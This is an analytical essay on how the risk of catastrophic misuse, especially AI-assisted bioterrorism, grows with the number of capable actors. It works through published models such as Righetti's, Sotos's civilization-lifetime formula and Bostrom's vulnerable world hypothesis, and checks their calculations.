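# How Catastrophic Misuse Risk Scales with the Number of Capable Actors

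## The question and the quantities it turns on

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to kill very many people or do comparable damage. For most of the twentieth century, only governments could attempt it, because the weapons involved took large industries and thousands of workers to build. Advances in biology and computing have since reduced the resources needed. Thousands of people can already create viruses from scratch without AI tools, according to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, and AI may add many more. Anyone deciding whether to restrict such a technology needs to know how the risk grows with the number of people who could use it to cause a catastrophe. Ten times as many people might mean ten times the risk, or more, or less.

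*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) both give the common warning that once many people hold a dangerous tool, a single one of them is enough to cause devastation. That is true, but it doesn't establish how quickly the chance of devastation rises as the tool spreads. In at least one published estimate, the chance rises more slowly than the number of capable people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. In this model, a future AI system that coaches novices raises the number of people worldwide who could engineer a virus about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

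### Four factors

A capable actor is a person, group or state that could carry out the harmful act if it chose to. Write N for the number of them. The attempt rate, a, is the number of attempts per capable actor per year, and it reflects motive, opportunity and deterrence. The success probability, s, is the chance that one attempt achieves the harm in question. Harm per success, H, is the expected deaths or damage from one successful attempt. Their product is expected harm, the average harm per year:

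expected harm = N × a × s × H

Suppose there are 10,000 capable actors, each makes an attempt on average once in 100,000 years, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success kills a million people. That works out at one attempt every ten years, one success every hundred, and expected harm of 10,000 deaths a year. (No actual year looks like the average. In about 99 years out of 100 nobody dies.)

Counterterrorism analysts have long used a coarser version of this product. *Danger Zone*, the Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than 60 articles and reports, gives the usual definition of terrorism risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. These correspond roughly to N × a, s and H. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005) recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security define the risk as expected annual consequences, which is the same as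 expected harm.

The closest published match to the four-factor form is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation SaferAI. It multiplies the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. It estimates actors and attempts separately because AI could give more people a reason to attack and could also let each attacker work faster. But its first factor is the number of actors who conduct a given type of attack, which is much smaller than the number who could.

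### Capable and willing

The attempt rate a is an average over all capable actors, nearly all of whom are unwilling and have a rate of zero, so a handful of people account for all of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme end of that handful the "apocalyptic residual", meaning the people who would choose mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Righetti's estimates suggest that the willing share may be very small. Among laboratory-trained biology PhDs with the skills to engineer a virus, he guesses that about 0.3 per million would try to use one as a weapon in a given year. That is one attempt per 3.3 million actor-years, where an actor-year is one capable actor existing for one year. Among people with those skills whose highest relevant qualification is a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, he guesses 0.03 per million. He bases these estimates mostly on analogies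 with rarer or more common kinds of violence, and his range for the PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million.

Two observations suggest a low rate. Biosecurity practitioners interviewed for Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* pointed out that an attacker cannot time or aim a virus and can hardly protect his own side without giving the plan away. For almost any practical goal, a bomb or a gun works better. Biological attacks have also stayed extremely rare, even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 biology and biomedical PhDs a year, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes. This rarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the chance of a lone-actor attack with an engineered virus is about 1% a year, as Righetti estimates, 25 years without one would still be about 78% likely.

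N is uncertain too. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, with more in industry. The other started from a larger population but applied stricter filters and estimated 40 to 70. Most of the gap came from disagreement about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice unauthorised work at night. N also depends on how "capable" is defined. Righetti counts someone as capable only if they would both complete the laboratory work and manage practical problems such as avoiding the police, so his N already includes part of what other modellers put into s.

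The distinction explains why Righetti's elevenfold increase in capable people yields only a sevenfold increase in risk. At baseline, PhDs contribute most of the risk. The people AI adds are mainly non-PhDs, who have much lower attempt rates, so the average willingness of the capable population falls as it grows. He partly offset this fall by doubling the non-PhDs' attempt rate in the AI scenario, because he expected more people to try something once they know it has become easier. Without the doubling, his central values give roughly a fourfold increase in risk. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* describes a similar pattern in conventional terrorism, where large concentrated groups have the intent and the means for very harmful attacks, while scattered individuals have better access to targets but less capability and commitment.

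### Expected harm and the chance of at least one catastrophe

"Risk" can mean the average harm per year or the probability that at least one catastrophe happens, and the two grow differently with N.

Let q be the chance that a given capable actor causes a catastrophe in a given year. When attempts are rare, q is very nearly a × s. The chance that this actor does not cause one is 1 − q. If the actors are independent of each other, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times, so

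P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ 1 − exp(−Nq)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − q is almost exactly −q when q is small. With q at one in a million:

| Capable actors (N) | Average number of catastrophes per year (Nq) | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

Going from 1,000 actors to 100,000 multiplies the probability by about 95, which is close to proportional. The next hundredfold increase multiplies it by only about ten, because a probability cannot exceed one. The average number of catastrophes rises a hundredfold both times. Expected harm is probably the better guide for a disaster that a society can suffer repeatedly. A disaster that nobody survives can happen only once, so the probability column is the relevant one in that case.

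The number of actors and the number of years are interchangeable in this formula. A thousand actors over a century produce the same 9.5% chance as 100,000 actors in a single year, because both amount to 100,000 actor-years. So a low annual risk is only limited reassurance if the capability cannot be withdrawn once it has spread.

Independence between attempts is a strong condition. Righetti puts the chance that at least one known virus design could start an epidemic at around 40%. Whether one could is the same for all attackers, so if none of the designs work, every attempt that uses them fails. For attacks that depend on known designs, the chance of at least one epidemic therefore levels off near 40% however large N becomes. Expected harm still rises in proportion to N, as long as each added attempt has the same average chance of success and would do the same harm if it succeeded.

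### Four possible shapes

Picture a chart with N along the bottom and yearly risk up the side.

In the proportional (or linear) model, the graph of expected harm against the number of capable actors is a straight line through the origin. Each added actor brings the same expected harm as the last, as in John Sotos's model of civilizations that master biotechnology. N × a × s × H gives this line if a, s and H stay constant as N changes.

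In a saturating model, the line flattens as the number of actors grows. One cause is the ceiling on probability in the table above. That ceiling doesn't limit expected harm, but expected harm may still flatten if later actors are less willing or less able than earlier ones, or if vulnerable targets run out.

In a threshold model, risk stays low until some quantity passes a certain level, then rises steeply. Limited defensive capacity could produce this pattern. If investigators can follow a hundred plots at once, the first hundred plotters add little risk and the next hundred add a lot. Bottlenecks can also produce it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack as a chain of stages and multiplies their probabilities of success. If a chain has two stages, with chances of 1% and 10%, making the second stage certain raises the overall chance of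 success only from 0.1% to 1%. If the chance of passing the first stage then rises to 50%, the overall chance also rises to 50%. The paper cautions that in biological attacks, a stage that an attacker can pass by several routes is less of a bottleneck than any single route would suggest.

The at-least-one formula has no threshold, though it can appear to have one. With N on a logarithmic scale, the rise from 0.1% to 9.5% to near certainty looks sudden, even though every actor in the example contributes the same small chance.

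Finally, the curve could fall if a × s × H shrinks faster than N grows. With ten times as many capable actors, a × s × H would have to drop below a tenth of its old value. This could happen if the technology that equips attackers helps defenders more, for instance through faster detection and treatment. Full offsets are harder to find than partial ones. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to an advanced AI model with hacking skills would add $67.9 billion in annual damage, counting no defensive benefits. Under their illustrative assumption that defensive AI cancels 75% of the damage from low-skill attacks, the added damage is still $30.7 billion a year.

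### What has to stay fixed

The simple answer to the opening question, that ten times the actors means ten times the risk, assumes that a, s and H stay constant as N grows. That is doubtful, because whatever makes more people capable probably also changes what already capable people can achieve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study to Murray and colleagues' methodology, contains nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and in seven of them current AI raises total risk. The number of actors, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage all contribute to the increase, and no single factor accounts for most of it across the models.

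The factors also affect each other. Righetti gives the example that someone who expects a weapon to take a year and have a 1% chance of working is less likely to start than someone who expects it to take three months and have a 20% chance. In his model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

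Multiplying averages can also mislead when the actors most likely to try are more or less likely than others to succeed. Suppose a million capable actors have an average attempt rate of one per million a year and an average success probability of 10%. Multiplying these gives 0.1 successes a year. But if half the actors make all the attempts and only the other half could succeed, the true number is zero, and if the half who try are also the half who could succeed, it is 0.2. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that methods built on the older three-part formula have limitations that can undermine their use in deciding where to spend on protection.

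N might stop being the right thing to count. Anterola and colleagues note that if AI systems start running attacks by themselves at machine speed, the volume of attacks may depend more on what the systems can do than on how many people are behind them. In the four-factor form, this would appear as a very large rise in a.

### Malice, accident and well-meant error

Accidents can come from any capable actor, whereas intentional misuse comes only from the few who are willing to cause harm. Every laboratory that handles a dangerous pathogen adds some chance of an escape, which depends on how much work it does and how carefully it does it.

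It can take far fewer actors to make a well-meant mistake likely than to make a malicious act likely. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes agents who all want the common good and who each judge separately whether to take some step, such as publishing a hazardous discovery. Each agent's estimate of the step's value contains a random error, and the step happens if even one agent thinks it worthwhile. The at-least-one formula applies here too, with q as the chance that an agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one. In the paper's example, the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so q is about 16%. With four agents, the probability that at least one makes the mistake is about 50%. If each actor instead has a one-in-a-million chance per year of acting maliciously, it takes roughly 690,000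 actors to reach 50% in a year.

The remedies also differ. Well-meaning agents who understand the problem can demand stronger evidence before acting alone, and Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the threshold for evidence should rise quickly with the number of agents. An actor who intends the harm has no reason to raise that threshold.

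## Models in which every capable actor adds the same risk

The simplest assumption about deliberate misuse is that each additional capable person adds the same amount of risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* states that the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions or billions is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make one. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2019) used the same assumption to model how long a civilization lasts once many of its members can destroy it.

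His model has two parameters. E is the number of people or other entities who control a means of ending civilization, and P is the probability that any one of them triggers it in a given year. Every trigger works, and the first one ends civilization. Everyone has the same P, nobody's choice affects anybody else's, and E and P stay constant. The chance that civilization still exists after y years is then

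C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

This is the complement of the at-least-one formula, with the number of actor-years, Ey, as the exponent. Setting C(y) to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time:

median = ln 2 / (−E ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7 / (EP)

The mean is longer, about 1/(EP), because a few lucky civilizations last a very long time.

E equals N, the number of capable actors. P equals q, the yearly chance that one capable actor causes the catastrophe. Because the model sets the success probability s to 1, P also equals the attempt rate a. H is the loss of the whole civilization.

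Suppose 10,000 people could end civilization and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year. The total annual risk, EP, is then about 0.001. The cumulative risk reaches 1% after about 10 years, and civilization's median survival time is near 700 years. With 100,000 such people, the risk reaches 1% after one year and the median falls to about 70 years.

### The Fermi paradox and Cooper's earlier model

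Sotos built the model partly to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilizations when there seem to be so many places for them to arise. Drake's equation, the standard way of estimating how many communicating civilizations exist, includes their average lifetime, L. In Sotos's model, L is less than 1/(EP). Half of the remaining civilizations die out in each median lifetime, so after 80 median lifetimes only one in 2^80, or about 10^24, remains. If all civilizations master biotechnology before they colonize other stars, that would be enough to explain why astronomers have found none.

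Sotos's model generalizes an earlier argument by Cooper (2013). In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper argued that any community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and will then destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

Sotos's summary of the earlier model gives a population of 10 billion, a yearly chance of one in ten million that a given person attacks, and a mean lifespan of 8,000 years for the civilization. These numbers are puzzling because ten billion people at that rate would launch about a thousand attacks a year. If every attack succeeded, the civilization would last about nine hours on average. A mean of 8,000 years fits only if about one attack in eight million succeeds, or if only about 1,250 of the 10 billion people are capable of a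 successful attack. The summary presumably omits a parameter that accounts for the difference. Without it, readers can't infer much from the 8,000-year figure about how risk depends on the number of actors.

### Who counts as able to end civilization

To estimate E, Sotos counted the author names on papers about "genetic techniques" in PubMed, an index of the biomedical literature. He found 1,555,661 names for 2008 to 2015, of which about 179,765 appeared on five or more papers. In a later essay, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos considered the possibility that an attacker would need a lot of money as well as knowledge, so he counted rich people and families instead: two dozen with $50 billion, 228 with $10 billion, and 2,755 with $1 billion.

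With P at one in ten million, these counts give very different medians:

| Who could end civilization | E | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| People and families with $50 billion | 24 | about 289,000 years |
| People and families with $10 billion | 228 | about 30,400 years |
| People and families with $1 billion | 2,755 | about 2,500 years |
| Authors of five or more papers | 179,765 | about 39 years |
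| All authors | 1,555,661 | about 4.5 years |

So the model can give almost any answer, depending on the proxy for capability. Authorship seems a poor proxy because author lists include statisticians, clinicians and laboratory heads who may never have done the relevant work, and omit technicians and company scientists who don't publish. Several people can also share a name. More importantly, an ordinary paper on genetic techniques is very weak evidence that its authors could end civilization. Righetti's estimate of 89,000 people who could engineer a virus is about half of Sotos's count of frequent authors, but almost any virus they could make would fall far short of ending civilization.

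The model represents defense only through E. If a vaccine or a quarantine would stop someone's weapon, that person cannot end civilization and isn't counted, so better defenses lower E. This is a reasonable way to describe a fixed level of defense, but it makes it easy to overlook that some of the people who join the field develop vaccines.

Sotos gives several reasons why defenses may not arrive in time. A microbe can spread widely before anyone develops and distributes a countermeasure. An attacker needs only one of the many possible attacks that defenders have to prepare for. Repairing a living body takes deeper knowledge than damaging it, and a treatment also has to be safe. Some medical research even aims to get around the immune system, so that it won't destroy the viruses doctors use in gene therapy. He grants that covid-19 vaccines came with unprecedented speed, but points out that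 scientists had failed to produce an HIV vaccine in 40 years.

These are good reasons to expect defenders to start behind, but they don't establish that civilization would collapse before the defenders caught up. E includes only people who could cause such a collapse.

### How likely each actor is to succeed

The assumption that every trigger works matters less if P is already the yearly chance of ending civilization, but it matters a lot if someone uses the rate of attempted mass killings as P. If only one attempt in a hundred would end civilization, the median time is a hundred times longer than the formula gives.

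Sotos says his predicted lifespans of decades to centuries hold even with optimistic values for human psychology and society, and he suggests in a later essay that even one in a million a year is probably too low for P. Righetti's figures imply a much smaller value. A 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic, spread over 89,000 capable people, is about 1.7 in 100 million per person per year. The 700-year example uses one in ten million, which is about six times as high, and Righetti's figure is for starting an epidemic of any kind.

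Suppose, for illustration, that one such epidemic in a hundred would end civilization. With 89,000 capable people, the median would then be about 46,000 years. With P at one in ten million, it would be 78 years. Righetti's inputs are guesses too, so this doesn't refute the shorter estimate. But the record of past attacks can at best show how often people try, and it contains no example of the success that P is supposed to measure.

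### When the number of actors grows

A constant E is hard to defend for a technology that is getting cheaper. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, argue that there is no basis for assuming a stable number of actors, because technological civilizations tend either to keep developing or to run out of resources.

Sotos does work out what growth would do. If the median is 600 years at constant E, it falls to about 190 years when E grows by 1% a year. Each actor still adds the same yearly risk, but actor-years pile up faster. If E grows continuously at rate g, then t years contain E(e^(gt) − 1)/g actor-years, and a median of M years at constant E becomes

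median with growth = ln(1 + gM) / g

Starting from 10,000 actors, the formula gives:

| Growth in the number of actors | Median if P is one in ten million | Median if P is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 693 years | 6,931 years |
| 1% a year | 208 years | 427 years |
| 5% a year | 73 years | 119 years |
| Doubling every 2 years | 16 years | 22 years |

With no growth, making everyone ten times less likely to attack makes civilization last ten times as long. If the number of actors doubles every two years, the same improvement adds less than seven years, because the number grows tenfold in that time. Slowing the growth helps much more. For someone who expects fast growth, the exact value of P therefore matters less, and how long the growth can continue matters more.

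Shovelain and Turchin expect the number of capable actors to grow quickly. They assume that the relevant technologies improve with a doubling time of around two years, as computer hardware has. They also point out that wealth is very unequally distributed, so when a product's price falls by half, the number of people who can afford it can more than double. With the figure they use for the United States, that number roughly triples. In their main example, the cumulative probability of catastrophe rises from 1.4% to 98.7% within ten years, and they call such a period a "dangerous decade".

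The paper is an unfinished draft, and its calculation for this example has two errors. The formula multiplies the current number of actors by all the years that have passed, as if everyone now capable had been capable from the start. It also doubles the number of actors every 1.4 years instead of every two. With both errors corrected, the same rise takes about 16 or 17 years, which is still very quick, so the main conclusion holds if the growth rate is right.

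The number of capable actors may well not double steadily. A person who can afford the equipment still has to learn to use it, and the price of hardware is a poor guide to how fast people acquire that skill. Shovelain and Turchin also raise the possibility that growth stops itself, because a smaller catastrophe could halt technological progress before a larger one becomes possible. AI assistance might also increase the number of capable actors in a single jump. Righetti's elevenfold increase, with P unchanged, would cut a median time to catastrophe of 693 years to 63 years, with no further decline after that.

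### Actors who differ from one another

Real people don't all have the same P, but in an appendix to the later essay, Sotos shows that only the sum of everyone's P matters, as long as nobody's P is above about 0.1 a year. Someone three times as dangerous as the rest counts as three people. The rule uses the same approximation as the at-least-one formula, which is that when every P is small, the logarithm of the survival probability is approximately minus the sum of the individual risks.

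One person can add more risk than thousands of others combined. If each of the 2,755 billionaires and billionaire families had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilization, the median time until one of them did so would be about 251 years. If one of them had a 15% yearly chance instead, the median would be 4.2 years.

When actors differ in how much risk they add, the proportional model holds only on average. Suppose ten people account for all the risk in a population of 10,000. Taking the capability away from 5,000 people at random halves the risk on average, but the risk doesn't change if those 5,000 would never have used it.

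Sotos applies the rule to a superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. He gives it a 5% yearly chance of ending civilization, equivalent to 50,000 biologists with a one-in-a-million chance each. He argues that its arrival would add little risk to a world where many humans can already end civilization. The superintelligence shortens the median survival time from 3.8 years to 3.0 if there are 180,000 such biologists, but from 231 years to 13 if there are 3,000. The argument therefore depends on the very high estimates of E from the authorship count.

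Measuring risk in years of lost life expectancy can also obscure the fact that every actor adds the same yearly risk. With 3,000 biologists who each pose a one-in-a-million risk per year, adding one more shortens civilization's median survival time by 28 days. With 30,000, adding one more shortens it by less than seven hours, because the median is already much shorter.

### Uncertainty that all actors share

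Sotos claims that spreading P around its mean always shortens survival. This is true if P varies between actors while its average stays fixed. The curve of ln(1 − P) bends downward, so the extra risk from the more dangerous actors slightly outweighs the reduction from the safer ones. But the effect is tiny at realistic values. In the 10,000-person example, putting all the risk on ten people shortens the 693-year median by less than two weeks.

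The claim fails when the spread represents uncertainty about a P that everyone shares. If P is known to be 0.001, the chance of surviving 1,000 actor-years is 0.999^1000, or 37%. Now suppose that P is either 0 for everyone or 0.002 for everyone, with even odds. The average P is still 0.001, but the chance of survival is 100% if P is 0 and 0.998^1000, or about 14%, if P is 0.002. The overall chance of survival is the average of the two, 57%.

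If 1,000 actors instead face one year of risk, and exactly half of them have a P of 0 and half a P of 0.002, survival is 37% again. At least one of the 500 dangerous actors will probably act, even though the other 500 are harmless. If all the actors share the same P, they may all turn out to be harmless.

This shared uncertainty seems unavoidable. Sotos treats a microbe that could collapse civilization as a possibility that nobody can rule out. If no such microbe is possible, P is zero for everyone who tries to make one. The chance that one is possible therefore caps the risk, much as Righetti's 40% caps the chance of an epidemic from known virus designs.

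Researchers who study how animals and people value delayed rewards reached the same mathematics from a different direction. An animal waiting for food may not know how likely it is to die before the food comes. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* applies this to machine learning: as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) reports, Sozou showed in 1998 that if the unknown hazard follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the expected chance of surviving for time t is

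1 / (1 + kt)

With a known hazard of k, the probability of survival would be e^(−kt), which shrinks much faster. *Why wait?* (2026) obtains a similar result for a broader family of distributions, in which the effective hazard declines with time. This decline can happen even if nothing becomes safer, because the dangerous cases tend to end early, so a long survival is evidence that the hazard was low all along.

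If k is 0.001 a year, as with 10,000 actors, the median survival time is 1,000 years, compared with 693 years for a known hazard. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 9%, compared with 0.005% for a known hazard.

This is a serious problem for the proposed solution to the Fermi paradox. If hazards vary across civilizations in this way, about one civilization in 81 survives 80 median lifetimes, instead of one in 10^24. The exponential distribution favors survival, because it gives some civilizations a hazard very close to zero. But the model explains the Fermi paradox only if nearly every civilization is dangerous to itself, and a high average hazard doesn't guarantee that.

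Over shorter periods, this shared uncertainty makes almost no difference. With the same k, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 0.990% if the hazard is uncertain and 0.995% if it is known.

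## Models with thresholds and interactions between actors

Sotos gave every actor the same P, so each new actor in his model adds as much risk as the last. Many warnings about spreading technology describe a more abrupt rise in risk, in which a civilization is fairly safe until some capability becomes easy enough and is in grave danger soon afterwards. Such a rise can come simply from growth in the number of independent actors, from differences in skill between people, or from actors affecting one another.

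### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

His main example, "easy nukes", is an alternative history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a little glass. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the alternative history, governments can't remove glass, metal and batteries from the world, and they can't keep the secret for long because other scientists will rediscover it.

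Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction too easily. The argument that such a technology would devastate civilization has four premises:

1. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point put mass destruction within easy reach of individuals or small groups.
2. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every attempt, and no global authority can make all states try.
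3. Human motives vary widely, and a few people (the apocalyptic residual) would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.
4. Enough of those few would have the technology for their separate acts to devastate civilization.

Bostrom calls the combination of weak policing, weak global governance and varied motives in the second and third premises the "semi-anarchic default condition". He concludes that devastation would be extremely likely unless the world left that condition. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

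How easy a technology must be to use before it threatens civilization depends on how much harm one use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a biological agent that could kill billions, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He offers no data for the figure, and it can't be the same for every technology. He notes that far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons than to take part in malicious hacking, so the willing share probably shrinks as the harm per success grows.

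### Why the residual seems to create a threshold

Suppose a share f of capable people belong to the residual, and each of them acts and succeeds. Replacing q with f in the at-least-one formula then gives the chance that N capable people include at least one member of the residual.

When N equals 1/f, the residual has one member on average and a 63% chance of having at least one. If f is one in a million, the chance of at least one member is 1% with 10,000 capable people, 10% with about 105,000 and 90% with 2.3 million. The chance therefore appears to have a threshold near 1/f, here a million people, even without a special mechanism, but N must grow 22-fold to raise it from 10% to 90%.

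The jump is sharper if devastation takes many attacks. In the easy-nukes story, one person destroys one city, and Bostrom expects hundreds of people to do so without coordinating. Suppose devastation means at least 100 destroyed cities. With the same f, its probability goes from 10% to 90% as N rises from about 87 million to 113 million, an increase of only 29%. The average number of destroyed cities still rises in proportion to N, so the threshold exists only because we defined devastation as at least 100 cities, and 99 would hardly be better. The threshold is also uncertain if f is. If f could be anywhere between one in a million and one in ten million, the threshold could be anywhere from roughly 100 million people to a billion.

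Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, which seems to contradict the proportional model. Nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require, so he spreads the probability evenly across powers of ten. Halving the residual helps only if the required number lies between the residual's new size and its old one, a gap of 0.3 of a power of ten. If the old residual was just large enough to meet the highest possible requirement, halving it removes about 10% of the risk when the possibilities span three powers of ten, and about 5% when they span six.

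That reasoning applies once almost everyone has the technology. Earlier, when only 10,000 laboratory workers can use it, halving f cuts the chance that at least one of them belongs to the residual from 1% to 0.5%. Bostrom accepts that screening these workers could make a real difference in the first few years, and that the delay would give governments time to prepare other measures.

### Objections to the hypothesis

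The first premise is the most disputed. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups' power to do harm had risen over time, whether by guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors do and found none.

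The missing trend counts against a steady growth in what small actors can do, at least up to 2018. It is much weaker evidence about a sudden discovery, because in the easy-nukes story the data would also be flat until the day Szilard had his idea. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives an example of how a danger could stay hidden. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and sands made of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would have no experience of fire and no reason to expect it. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread across the planet. (Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations to check that it would burn.)

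Nielsen also admits that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense. A cheap technology that wiped everyone out would show that such technologies exist, but not that their discovery was nearly inevitable. He contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and he places a range of positions between the two. He adds that how dangerous a technology is depends on its surroundings. Fire does less damage where there are fire brigades and materials that don't burn, and whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on existing immunity. In the four-factor formula, s and H therefore depend on the surroundings as well as on the invention, so the same discovery could be a black ball in one decade but manageable in another.

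Bostrom argues that a general defense against such technologies would take extremely effective policing, probably with universal surveillance, and stronger global governance. Hanson also thinks that extreme cases are a bad guide to policy and that Bostrom neglects the new dangers of more powerful government. Bostrom does say that surveillance could entrench despotic regimes, and he doesn't decide whether the benefits would outweigh the risks overall.

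One of those dangers, totalitarianism, could raise the risk that surveillance is meant to reduce. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković points out that the membership of the residual can change, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of its members. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion. If he is right, heavier surveillance could increase the number of people it is meant to catch. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged.

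His main illustration is fictional, so the size of the effect is unknown. Under the formula, if surveillance doubled the residual, it would have to stop more than half of all attempts to make the world safer. Shrinking the residual also has a limited effect. Halving f moves the apparent threshold from one million capable people to two million, which delays reaching it by only two years if N doubles every two years. Ćirković accepts that the residual would not fall to zero and defends his proposal as a way to gain time.

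### When the task gets easier

A real threshold can appear when risk is plotted against the difficulty of the task. Suppose that skill follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, among 10 million people with some relevant training. Someone can carry out the harmful act only if their skill exceeds a certain level, measured in standard deviations above the mean. Better tools lower that level one step at a time. The last column keeps Bostrom's figure of one in a million for f:

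| Skill required | Capable people | Increase from the row above | Chance that at least one is in the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | about 320 | | 0.03% |
| 3 standard deviations | 13,500 | 43-fold | 1.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 227,500 | 17-fold | 20% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.6 million | 7-fold | 80% |

Every capable person still adds the same risk, so a chart of expected harm against N would be a straight line. The steepness comes from how quickly N grows as difficulty falls. Few people are in the far tail of a bell curve, and each step toward the middle takes in far more of them. The risk would still be close to 1% after the first 40-fold increase, so someone who judged the danger by that increase could badly underestimate the effect of the next two steps.

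As skill requirements fall, each step multiplies the number of capable actors by less than the step before, so an initial burst of growth slows down. Falling prices instead give steady exponential growth. In Shovelain and Turchin's calculation, the number of buyers triples each time the price of the equipment halves, whatever the starting price.

The estimate of N assumes a bell curve and is very sensitive to that assumption. Setting the required skill at 3.5 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3 changes N about sixfold. This may partly explain why experts disagree so widely about how many people could misuse viral genomes. A demanding task also usually takes several skills, and someone exceptional at one may be ordinary at the others.

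### From groups to individuals

Some tasks require a team. Recruiting one is dangerous for an attacker because anyone he approaches may go to the police. Suppose each person he approaches has a 10% chance of joining and a 5% chance of reporting him, and otherwise declines and keeps quiet. He then has a two in three chance of getting each recruit before anyone reports him, and about a 20% chance of getting all four if he needs four.

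A tool that lets him work alone removes this obstacle. Five times as many plots would get past the recruiting stage, even though nobody has become more willing. The tool would also add people who could never have led a team because they have no followers or trust nobody. N would then count capable individuals instead of capable groups.

Sandberg's comparison, which Hanson quoted, suggests that team size has mattered more than money. A Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar on the lethality index he used, but the heavier weapons need large support teams. Ćirković expects that even a Type-1 vulnerability would require a minimum number of coordinated people. If so, willing individuals who can't organize add little risk until that minimum falls to one.

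A team requirement gives only partial protection, however. Bostrom cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as organizations that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. If a weapon could kill billions, a handful of such organizations would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Attacks that overlap or inspire others

The models so far assume that no attack changes the effect of another. This assumption fails if several attacks happen at once and together exceed what emergency services can handle. Turchin, Green and Denkenberger argue in *Artificial Multipandemic as the Most Plausible and Dangerous Global Catastrophic Risk* that many simultaneous outbreaks would overwhelm the World Health Organization and other health services. They contrast this with the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which many organizations defeated, after a half-year delay, by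 sending their best resources to a single epicenter. If outbreaks occurred in many places, organizations could not concentrate their resources this way, and doctors would struggle to tell the diseases apart.

Their calculation leaves this effect out. They assume that each pandemic kills half of the people still alive, regardless of the other pandemics, so 20 of them would reduce a population of 10 billion to about 10,000. The first would kill 5 billion people and the twentieth only about 10,000. Total deaths therefore saturate in this model, and only extinction has a threshold. They call the calculation a best case because it ignores interactions.

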